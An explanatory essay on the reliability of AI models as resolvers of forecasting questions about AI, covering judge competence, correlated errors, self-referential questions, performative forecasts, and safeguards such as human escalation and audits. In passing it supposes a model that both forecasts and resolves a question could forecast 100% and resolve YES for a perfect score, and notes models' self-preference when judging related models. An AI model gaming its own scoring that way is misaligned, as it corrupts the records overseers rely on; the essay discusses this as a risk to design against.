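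Any competent resolver would answer YES to a question about whether Claude led at least a quarter of the work "according to Anthropic". To resolve whether Claude actually did, somebody would have to check the ratings against the records. People with access to the records could do this by rating a random sample of 300 tasks themselves, which would give the true share to within about five percentage points.

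## What goes wrong when the verdict depends on the judge's own ability?

A resolver can be unbiased and still not know enough to judge. Suppose a question asks whether any AI system will be able to referee biology papers as well as an experienced biologist by the end of 2027. If no AI can, then the model resolving the question can't either, and it may accept a demonstration that a biologist would reject. That makes the model least reliable when the right answer is NO. Most questions don't have this problem. For example, a model's ability to read election results doesn't depend on who won.

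### How much a YES is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Say there is a 30% chance, before anyone looks at the evidence, that an AI has the skill. If one does, the judge answers YES 95% of the time, which is its true-positive rate. If none does, the judge still answers YES with probability f, its false-positive rate. After a YES verdict, the chance that an AI really has the skill is

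0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × f)

For a competent judge, the false-positive rate f might be 5%, which gives a YES verdict an 89% chance of being right. For a judge that lacks the skill, f might be 25%, and the chance drops to 62%. Over 1,000 such questions, the second judge would return YES 460 times when only 300 milestones had happened. Its NO verdicts would still be right about 97% of the time.

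The false-positive rate also depends on the system being judged. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder for a checking model to spot. A judge might wrongly pass 5% of weak systems but a far larger share of near-expert systems, and people most want a verdict when systems are close to expert level. For this reason, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats the two rates as quantities to estimate and allows them to differ between groups of questions.

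A judge that lacks a skill can also fail to recognise it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance, and compared the grades with those of human analysts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer itself and only 0.21 on questions it couldn't. Current models can answer many more questions than GPT-4o, but they probably have the same problem with harder questions.

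Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' multiple-choice tests. The judge gave too much credit to models weaker than itself, because they often made the same mistakes and it marked those answers correct. It gave too little credit to stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

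A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of two models, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and ten others right, and model B gets those 80 and fifteen others right. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, although B answered more questions correctly.

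If the judge in the biology example recognised real skill only 60% of the time and kept its 25% false-positive rate, the probability that the AI had the skill would be about 50% after a YES and 19% after a NO.

Experts can correct for a weak judge by marking some of the answers themselves, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge then saves them at most half the work. If 200 expert-marked answers would measure a model's score precisely enough without the judge, experts must still mark at least 100 with it, however many answers the judge marks. The result applies when the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers, and when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

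### Why asking again doesn't help

If three independent judges, each with a 25% false-positive rate, all answered YES to the biology question, the chance that an AI had the skill would rise from 62% to 96%. But three runs of one model aren't independent. If the model wrongly answers YES because it lacks enough knowledge of biology, it will probably make the same mistake all three times, and the chance stays close to 62%.

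Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the main experiment, ten judges built from five small open models picked the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three different companies. As more judges are added, the number of independent judges they count as approaches one divided by the correlation, so even a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.56 would count as fewer than two.

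The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain but doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. On that first set of questions, the majority vote of the three judges did slightly better than the judges did on average. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbots' answers, the judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

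A larger panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

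*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It used a panel of different models to choose among twelve candidate answers to each problem. On one benchmark, the panel got 56.7% right, compared with 36.7% for choosing the original model's most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors. But errors are more likely to differ when a problem has thousands of possible wrong answers than on a yes-or-no question, where every model that is wrong gives the same answer.

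### Is checking easier than doing?

A judge can sometimes check work it couldn't do itself. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Bosse and colleagues call this asymmetry common and rely on it to screen their machine-written questions.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that got 60% of its steps right would judge 60% correctly just by approving all of them. The result therefore shows that the models could find some of their errors, but not that they could find most of them.

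Checking is easier when a program can do it. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof that no human or model could have found, and a set of tests can show whether code works. An answer key helps in a similar way. When Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct answer written by a person, its kappa on the questions it couldn't answer itself rose from 0.21 to 0.67. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged better with human answers than GPT-4o did with its own answers.

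Many of the most interesting questions about AI have no answer key. One is whether an AI has good research taste, meaning that it picks problems worth working on. It may take years to see which problems were worth it, and experts will disagree in the meantime. Checking a long project takes nearly as much skill as doing it, because its quality depends on hundreds of decisions, and a judge would have to understand most of them to know whether better ones were available.

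A judge that can't think of a way to make a system misbehave may conclude that there isn't one. A single demonstration of serious harm can show that a system is unsafe, but harmless tests can't prove that it is safe, however many are run.

A single law exam shows the difference between the two kinds of task. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could consult relevant documents, but it didn't do as well at practical legal writing. When another model graded the work, its marks differed substantially from those of human assessors. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones would presumably write better, but the grading problem could remain wherever the grader is no better at law than the candidate.

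Even when a computer has checked a proof, somebody has to judge whether it proves the right statement, as with Navier–Stokes. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise part of statistics in Lean, calls a valid proof of a wrongly written statement the most dangerous kind of failure it encountered. The project found three wrongly written statements that an AI had approved in several rounds of checking its own work. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which doesn't work if the curve can rise above the rectangle. The AI kept failing to prove these statements and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples.

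People don't always check the statement either. In the Manifold market on David Budden's claimed proof, traders gave a 24% chance that it addressed the wrong problem. One commenter pointed out that software can detect an unproven assumption, while checking the statement may take a lot of manual work. Once somebody finds such an assumption, people tend to stop looking. The market's creator therefore decided that if the proof used an unproven assumption and nobody had checked the statement, the market would resolve as an incomplete proof.

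Models can help with this kind of check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a language model to look for mismatches between Lean statements and the problems they are meant to express. The model checks for one type of error at a time and marks uncertain cases for review. This approach again relies on a model understanding the mathematics.

### Questions with no stable verdict

Even a perfectly competent judge can't resolve some questions correctly. Suppose a model is the official resolver for a question about itself, "Will this model resolve this question NO?" If the model answers YES, then it didn't resolve the question NO, so the right answer was NO. If it answers NO, then it did, so the right answer was YES. The question has the same structure as the sentence "This sentence is false".

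With YES in place of NO, the question has the opposite problem, because either verdict makes itself correct.

| Question for an AI resolver | Right answer if it says YES | Right answer if it says NO | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this model resolve this question NO? | NO | YES | None |
| Will this model resolve this question YES? | YES | NO | Both |
| Has an AI ever resolved a question on this site? | YES | YES | YES only |
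| Did another model score 90% on MathTest by June 30? | NO | NO | NO only |

Annulling the first question would be sensible, but it wouldn't remove the paradox. An annulment isn't a NO, so the literal answer to the question would still be NO. Handing the decision to a person does remove the paradox, because the verdict in the question and the official verdict are then separate. The person can wait for the model's verdict and then report what it was.

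Forecasters who knew that the model answers YES to such puzzles 80% of the time could forecast 80% on the first question and be well calibrated against the official record, even though every verdict in that record would be wrong.

The last row of the table isn't self-referential, even if the resolver and the other model are closely related. The score on June 30 was below 90% whatever the resolver decides. Likewise, when one copy of Claude judges what another copy did last month, the judge may show self-preference or share the other copy's blind spots, but there is still a right answer that a better judge could find. The test for self-reference is whether the right answer would change if the resolver gave the other verdict.

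The Metaculus question on when AI will resolve the site's yes-or-no questions is close to self-referential. The part about 2025 has resolved NO. An older version of the Metaculus page showed a 90% chance for 2040 and 96% for 2050. The question isn't paradoxical as long as human administrators resolve it. But if an AI resolved one of the later parts, its decision would be part of the evidence for YES, even if it answered NO.

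The strength of that evidence would depend on whether one resolution by an AI is enough or AI has to do it routinely. Deadlines also weaken the effect. An AI that resolved the 2030 part in January 2031 would be too late to count for 2030, though it could count for 2035.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Beeminder's *The Theory And Practice Of Predicting One's Own Behavior* gives the example of someone who publicly announces a 75% chance of keeping up a daily language-learning streak all year. The announcement makes the person more likely to do it, so 75% is too low.

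Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(p) for the chance of the event after somebody publishes the forecast p. A forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the chance, at least one fixed point must exist. For a yes-or-no event, the graph of f runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p. Verdicts have no such guarantee because there is nothing between YES and NO, and the first question in the table has no fixed point.

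There can also be several. In their example, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published, so the newspaper's first guess helps determine whether the bank survives. If it prints 50%, the chance becomes 47.6%, and repeated corrections bring it down towards 10%. If it prints 70%, the chance becomes 71.8%, and repeated corrections push it up towards 90%.

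Ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward accurate forecasts in such cases. Suppose publishing a forecast p about an AI company's next model changes the chance of success to 0.3 + 0.5p, because optimistic forecasts attract investors. The only accurate forecast is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80%, so it is 20 points too high, but its expected score is better, at 0.20.

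Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations. A rule is strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. If the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an accurate one as desired, but only for questions with two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs rules that avoid this in a model that includes audits.

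A model that both forecasts and resolves a question has the most influence, because it could forecast 100%, resolve the question YES and get a perfect score.

### Markets without a judge

If nobody is competent to judge a question, one option is a self-resolving market, which has no judge and pays out according to something inside the market, usually its own final price. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) proposes this for events in the distant future and for what would have happened under other circumstances. It might also seem attractive for questions about an AI's research taste.

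Manifold's topic page *Self-resolving* explains why the simple version of a self-resolving market is a bad idea. Nothing ties the price to the question, so traders profit by guessing what other traders will pay. The page compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by picking the face that others will pick. It recommends resolving to a poll instead, or giving each market a chance of a proper investigation and cancelling it otherwise. With a 10% chance, an expert panel would judge only about one question in ten and traders would still have a reason to forecast the truth, but good forecasts would earn nothing nine times out of ten.

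The experimental evidence for self-resolving markets is thin. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving information markets*, ran ordinary and self-resolving markets that were otherwise identical and found that their prices were significantly correlated. That is encouraging, but correlated prices can both be wrong. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on scientific replications in which researchers paid traders based on final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected an ordinary resolution, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave without one.

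Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have a more careful design. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few traders get a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If a trader changes the forecast from q′ to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

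r × ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

The final forecast stands in for the truth because the final trader has seen the most information. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning each trader does best by being honest if the others are.

The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have private information that is independent given the true answer. Language models trading against each other would probably violate the last assumption, since even models from different companies share many errors. The final trader has more information than the others but not necessarily more skill. If none of the traders can tell an expert referee of biology papers from a convincing imitation, the final forecast will contain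 their shared mistake, and the market will reward them for agreeing with it.

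## How should a question about AI be written and judged if a model is to resolve it?

Few questions about AI require a market without a judge. For most, better wording, careful choice of models and human review of doubtful cases would prevent many of the wrong verdicts described so far. These safeguards all take time or money, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### Rewriting a weak question

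Suppose somebody asks about an imaginary benchmark, "Will AI solve MathTest on its own by 2028?" It's unclear whose scores count. "Solve" could mean scoring 90% or getting every problem right. "On its own" could rule out calculators or only human help, and "by 2028" could mean by the start of that year or by the end.

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* has a similar example about Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. Waymo "expanding" to London could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a first paying passenger, and these could be months apart. The guide recommends deciding which event counts and naming the document that would prove it. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings.

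A version that a model could resolve might be "Will an AI system released in 2027 score at least 90% on MathTest, according to the organisers?", with these criteria:

1. The system must first become available to the public or to paying customers between 00:00 UTC on January 1 and 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2027.
2. Only the organisers' leaderboard for version 2 of the test counts. Developers' own announcements don't count, and neither does press coverage of them.
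3. The organisers must run the test themselves, and nobody may help the system once it has seen the first problem. It may use software tools. A team of agents entered under one name is one system.
4. The organisers have until 23:59 UTC on March 1, 2028 to post the score.
5. The question's administrator saves a copy of the leaderboard in the Wayback Machine on the first of every month and again at the final deadline. At least one saved copy must show the score.
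6. A score on part of the test doesn't count. If the organisers post several complete runs of one system, the average counts.
7. If the organisers withdraw version 2 before any system qualifies, the administrator annuls the question.
8. If the saved copies are missing or unreadable, the resolver answers "can't tell" and a person decides.

The first and fourth rules separate the date a system came out from the date the organisers tested it. In the earlier MathTest example, the organisers posted a score of 91% two days after the deadline, so the literal answer was an unhelpful NO. Under these rules such a score would count, but forecasters might wait up to two months longer for the verdict.

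The last two rules work only if the resolver's answer format includes those options, unlike the formats that Kota and FutureSearch used.

Bosse and colleagues give similar instructions to the model that writes their questions. The model must define every important term, include a start date and a time zone, and write a question that a person could check in about ten minutes. It must also avoid relying on sources that may never exist. Their example of a bad question is whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Such a report might never appear, or might appear long after the deadline.

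The same prompt suggests replacing a vague event with a specific sign of it, such as a number of missiles fired instead of "war". This makes a question easier to judge, but the sign can stop matching what people care about. The question about "weakly general AI" used this method, and one of its conditions now depends on how many old exams were in a developer's training data.

The rewritten MathTest question also covers less than the original. "On its own" now means only that nobody helped during the test. No organiser supervises an AI system while it tries to prove a new theorem, so a question about such a proof would need to list the permitted help, such as choosing the problem or passing ideas between groups of agents. The developer would also have to publish a record of what its staff did. Even then, a person would probably have to judge whether the record was complete.

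Metaculus advises question writers to make the title match the resolution conditions and to leave the dull details to the fine print. The resolver should see all the fine print. FutureSearch warns that a tidied-up summary can drop the edge cases that decide close calls. Software that rewrites a question before searching, as Chainlink's does, should therefore also give the model the original criteria.

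### Filtering out questions that a model can't resolve

Bosse and colleagues filtered 14,073 draft questions for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, which left 1,499, some of them still flawed. Outside forecasters rated 149 of these, accepting 112 and calling 25 trivial or uninteresting. (The paper prints 122 instead of 112, but its percentage and the total both imply 112.) The remaining 12, about one in twelve, looked flawed to a forecaster even though a model had given them the top mark for clarity.

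The filtered set's estimated annulment rate of 3.9% is about half of Metaculus's, but the sample was small and the true rate could be as high as 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues don't report how well their resolver does on the drafts they rejected, so we can't tell how much of its 95% accuracy is due to the filters. An expert could find out by resolving 100 of the rejected drafts by hand, which would take about 22 hours at 13 minutes each.

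If questions about AI are filtered, those about leaderboards would probably pass, while those about research taste or autonomy would mostly fail. A tournament built from the remaining questions would measure how well people forecast benchmark scores, which are only part of AI progress. It would be better to send the interesting rejected questions to a human resolver than to discard them.

An author can also test the wording before the question opens. FutureSearch suggests reading the reasoning of forecasting models, because if it focuses on what the question means instead of what will happen, the criteria are too loose. The author could also test the resolver on invented evidence, such as a file containing a company's claim of 92% and a leaderboard without the score. If the model wrongly answers YES, the author can still fix the prompt.

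### Choosing the judges

Self-preference is a reason not to let a model or its close relatives judge the model's own work. But when a question is about whether any AI will do something, nobody knows in advance whose system will qualify. The administrator could name judge models from five developers when the question opens, then exclude the verdict of any model whose developer made the system being judged.

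For the Navier–Stokes proof, this rule would exclude OpenAI's model. It might have to exclude Anthropic's too, since Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians in the dispute over credit, works there. Three judges would remain. The rule makes the most sense when the judges must decide how far to believe a company's own account. It helps little with a question about a number on a saved leaderboard, and it could lower accuracy if it removes the most capable judge.

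Models from different developers still share many of their errors, so Kota's best vote gained only about one percentage point over the best single model. On 311 politics questions, the vote was right 79.4% of the time and the best single model 76.2%. On 80 election questions, the vote did worse, at 91.3% against 95.0%. Kota found that two wrong models had sometimes outvoted a correct one on these election questions, but the gap is only three questions, so it could be luck.

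### When to call in a person

Kota sorted the 1,189 questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below 0.91, the median. The table shows how often the majority was right.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.9% of 563 questions | 75.4% of 415 |
| Two against one | 56.5% of 46 | 58.2% of 165 |

If the system settles only the questions in the top left cell, it handles 47% of all questions and makes 12 mistakes. Of the other 626 questions, the majority was right on 435, or 69.5%. Sending all 626 to people would catch 191 of the 203 errors.

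People would then have to judge more than half of the questions, which would take about 136 hours at 13 minutes each, and probably longer because these are the hard ones. If people were right on 98% of the escalated questions, the combined system would be right on 97.9% of the whole set, but that would fall to 91.1% if they were right on only 85%.

This experiment has too few AI questions to show how many would need escalating. The models disagreed on four of the ten science and technology questions, compared with 18% of the whole set. The results for the 50 company questions are more worrying, because the majority got 21 wrong but the models disagreed on only ten. So at least 11 of the 40 unanimous verdicts on companies (more than a quarter) were wrong, compared with 12% of all unanimous verdicts. Low confidence may have flagged most of these errors, but Kota doesn't report confidence by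 subject.

In Kota's set, where nearly a quarter of the questions were about sports, 53% needed a person to resolve them. Most AI questions in their usual wording probably would too. A leaderboard question with criteria like those above is more likely to get an automatic verdict. A question about whether a proof was the AI's own work should always go to a person.

AI questions are more dangerous when the models confidently agree on a wrong answer, for example because they all relied on press coverage of a company's 92% figure. The operator should therefore also escalate some questions regardless of the models' confidence, for example if all the evidence comes from a company with a stake in the verdict, if no archived copy of the evidence exists, or if the answer depends on a word the criteria don't define.

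### Freeze the judge or upgrade it?

Hall's essay for a16z crypto proposes committing to an exact model when a contract opens. This works only if the model still exists when the contract closes.

FutureSearch's main resolver in January 2026 was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google released on November 18, 2025 and shut down 111 days later, on March 9, 2026. Requests that used its name then went to a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A market that had committed to the old name would have got a different judge, possibly without anyone noticing. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google will do something similar with Gemini 4 Argon on December 15, 2026, 63 days after its general release.

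According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to its retired models fail instead of being redirected, which is safer for a market because somebody will notice. Claude Opus 4.5, the tie-breaker in FutureSearch's system, is due to retire on January 22, 2027. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, but it guarantees none of the models on its list beyond November 9, 2027, so a question that closes in 2035 can't count on any of them.

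Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could run an old one to judge a question. But the market would depend on Anthropic's willingness to do so. An open model is safer because anyone can keep a copy, although they would need suitable hardware and software to run it in 2035.

By then, a frozen model's training data would also be at least nine years old. The data would include nothing about recent AI systems or tests, so the model might rate real evidence about them as implausible. It would probably also be much easier to fool than newer models, and anyone who wanted a particular verdict would have had years to practice getting it from the model.

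Upgrading the judge avoids most of this but changes the rules for people who have already made forecasts. Nunes and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus enforced the letter of a rule much more often than Gemini Pro 1.5. Someone forecasting in 2026 whether an AI will do something "autonomously" by 2035 can't know how a 2034 model will interpret that word.

For a question that closes within a few months, freezing the model seems best. For a longer question, the administrator could instead freeze the method of choosing the model. The criteria might specify whichever model from each of three named developers ranks highest 90 days before the question closes. Each candidate would first have to resolve 200 old questions with known answers, including some chosen to test how literally it applies rules. This method would keep people who plan to deceive the actual judge from testing it in advance, though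 it would also keep traders from doing so.

### Can anyone rerun the verdict?

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that people couldn't check a committed model's verdict, because the losing side could rerun the model and get the opposite result.

Engineers can make a model's output exactly repeatable, but this slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation to how many requests a server handles at once, which changes the order of the arithmetic. When the lab fixed the order, 1,000 runs of a small open model gave identical output, but the server could handle about 61.5% less work. Another team later reduced that loss to about 34%.

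Software settings meant to make a model's output repeatable don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested such settings in two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, three of the four set-ups passed every test. With another, all four failed some comparisons in every category, such as when the server split up a prompt differently. Their own program, Vosti, gave identical results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable modes but slower than SGLang's.

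Exact reproducibility matters if a market punishes operators whose output doesn't match a rerun. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which other people rerun a disputed computation and compare the results, so a difference of even one bit could make an honest operator look dishonest. According to Bankless, the system produced identical output in 10,000 test runs, but everyone who checks a result must use the same model of graphics processor.

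People outside the company can't do this with a closed commercial model, and they now have less control over its randomness than when Hall made the proposal in January 2026. Lowering a setting called temperature makes a model's answers vary less, but Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its programming interface.

A market may not need identical text, though, because two explanations that differ but both end in NO lead to the same payouts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which reruns with fixed settings matched on more than 98% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. In the paper's own tests, code was the same every time, while prose varied in wording.

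If a model's verdict varies between runs, the operator can run it many times and use the majority verdict. Suppose a model answers NO in 70% of runs on the same evidence. The majority will be NO with a probability of 92% over 11 runs and above 99.99% over 101 runs, so anyone who repeated all 101 runs would almost certainly get the same verdict. Voting reduces random variation, but a model that usually misreads a rule will still reach the wrong majority almost every time. If the runs split almost evenly, a person should decide.

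Both methods need a saved copy of every page the model read. Even a repeatable model may give a different answer next month if its web search finds different pages. Kota's software stored the evidence for each question, which made later runs comparable. Someone still has to check that the evidence was genuine and complete. Gensyn, which sells reproducible settlement, acknowledges that reproducibility doesn't make a judge infallible, but argues that it lets people trace a bad verdict to a particular prompt, model and run.

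### Checking a sample

None of these safeguards shows how often the resolver is wrong. For that, people have to resolve a random sample themselves, without seeing the model's answers. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n questions is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 questions is 4.9%. An auditor who checks 300 questions and finds no errors can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 13 minutes per question, the audit takes 65 hours.

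Current resolvers would probably fail this audit. At FutureSearch's estimated error rate of 4.9%, an auditor should expect to find about 15 errors in a sample of 300. Even the unanimous and confident verdicts in Kota's experiment were wrong 2.1% of the time, and at that rate only about one sample in 600 would be free of errors. The audit would still be useful for showing what kinds of mistakes the resolver makes and in which direction.

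The sample must consist of AI questions for the result to apply to them, and an operator may struggle to find 300 that have already resolved. Many of those would also share sources. If 40 questions depend on the same leaderboard, a resolver that misreads it could get all 40 wrong, so they provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated questions. The formula also assumes that the auditor makes no mistakes. Having two people check every question would help catch them, but it would double the work to 130 hours.

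Audits also go out of date when the model changes. An operator whose model lasted only 63 days would need another 65 hours of staff time to audit its replacement.

### Who should have the last word?

People can do things that model resolvers currently can't or don't do well, such as phoning a benchmark's organisers, asking a company for its prompts, or hiring a mathematician to read a proof. They also seem more willing to annul a question, and participants can hold a named person responsible for a decision. Having a second model check for errors may not be an adequate substitute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites research in which language models were much worse than people at detecting errors, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

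But human judges can have bets on the outcome, as many of UMA's voters did. They are slow, and they disagree about vague criteria too. If they can overrule a model for any reason, traders will have to forecast the judges' opinions as well as the event. Hall's essay for a16z crypto proposes that people choose the models and set the rules instead of deciding individual cases. That should work well for leaderboards but badly for claims of autonomy, because few people could write adequate rules for those in advance.

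The stakes also matter. Metaculus has fully automated both the writing and the resolution of questions in MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments for forecasting programs with $1,000 in prizes. It expects the results to be "slightly noisier" than those of its main tournaments, which have $50,000 in prizes. Accepting that noise seems sensible when the purpose is to give developers quick feedback, but it would be unwise for a question that a government might use to decide when to regulate AI.

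People should be able to appeal a model's verdict on an important AI question to human reviewers, whose decision is final, but they should have to identify the rule that the model misapplied or the evidence that it missed. The reviewers should have no bets on the question and should reach their own verdict before reading the model's. Traders who have lost a lot of money will appeal even correct verdicts, and appeals will miss some errors because nobody may bother to challenge a wrong verdict in a research dataset. Of these checks, only a random audit could find the errors that nobody has a reason to report.

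This would still save a lot of work. In FutureSearch's set of 1,499 questions, a person would have needed about 28 hours to review the 131 on which the Gemini agents disagreed. Auditing 300 others would have brought the total to about 93 hours, compared with 325 for resolving every question by hand.
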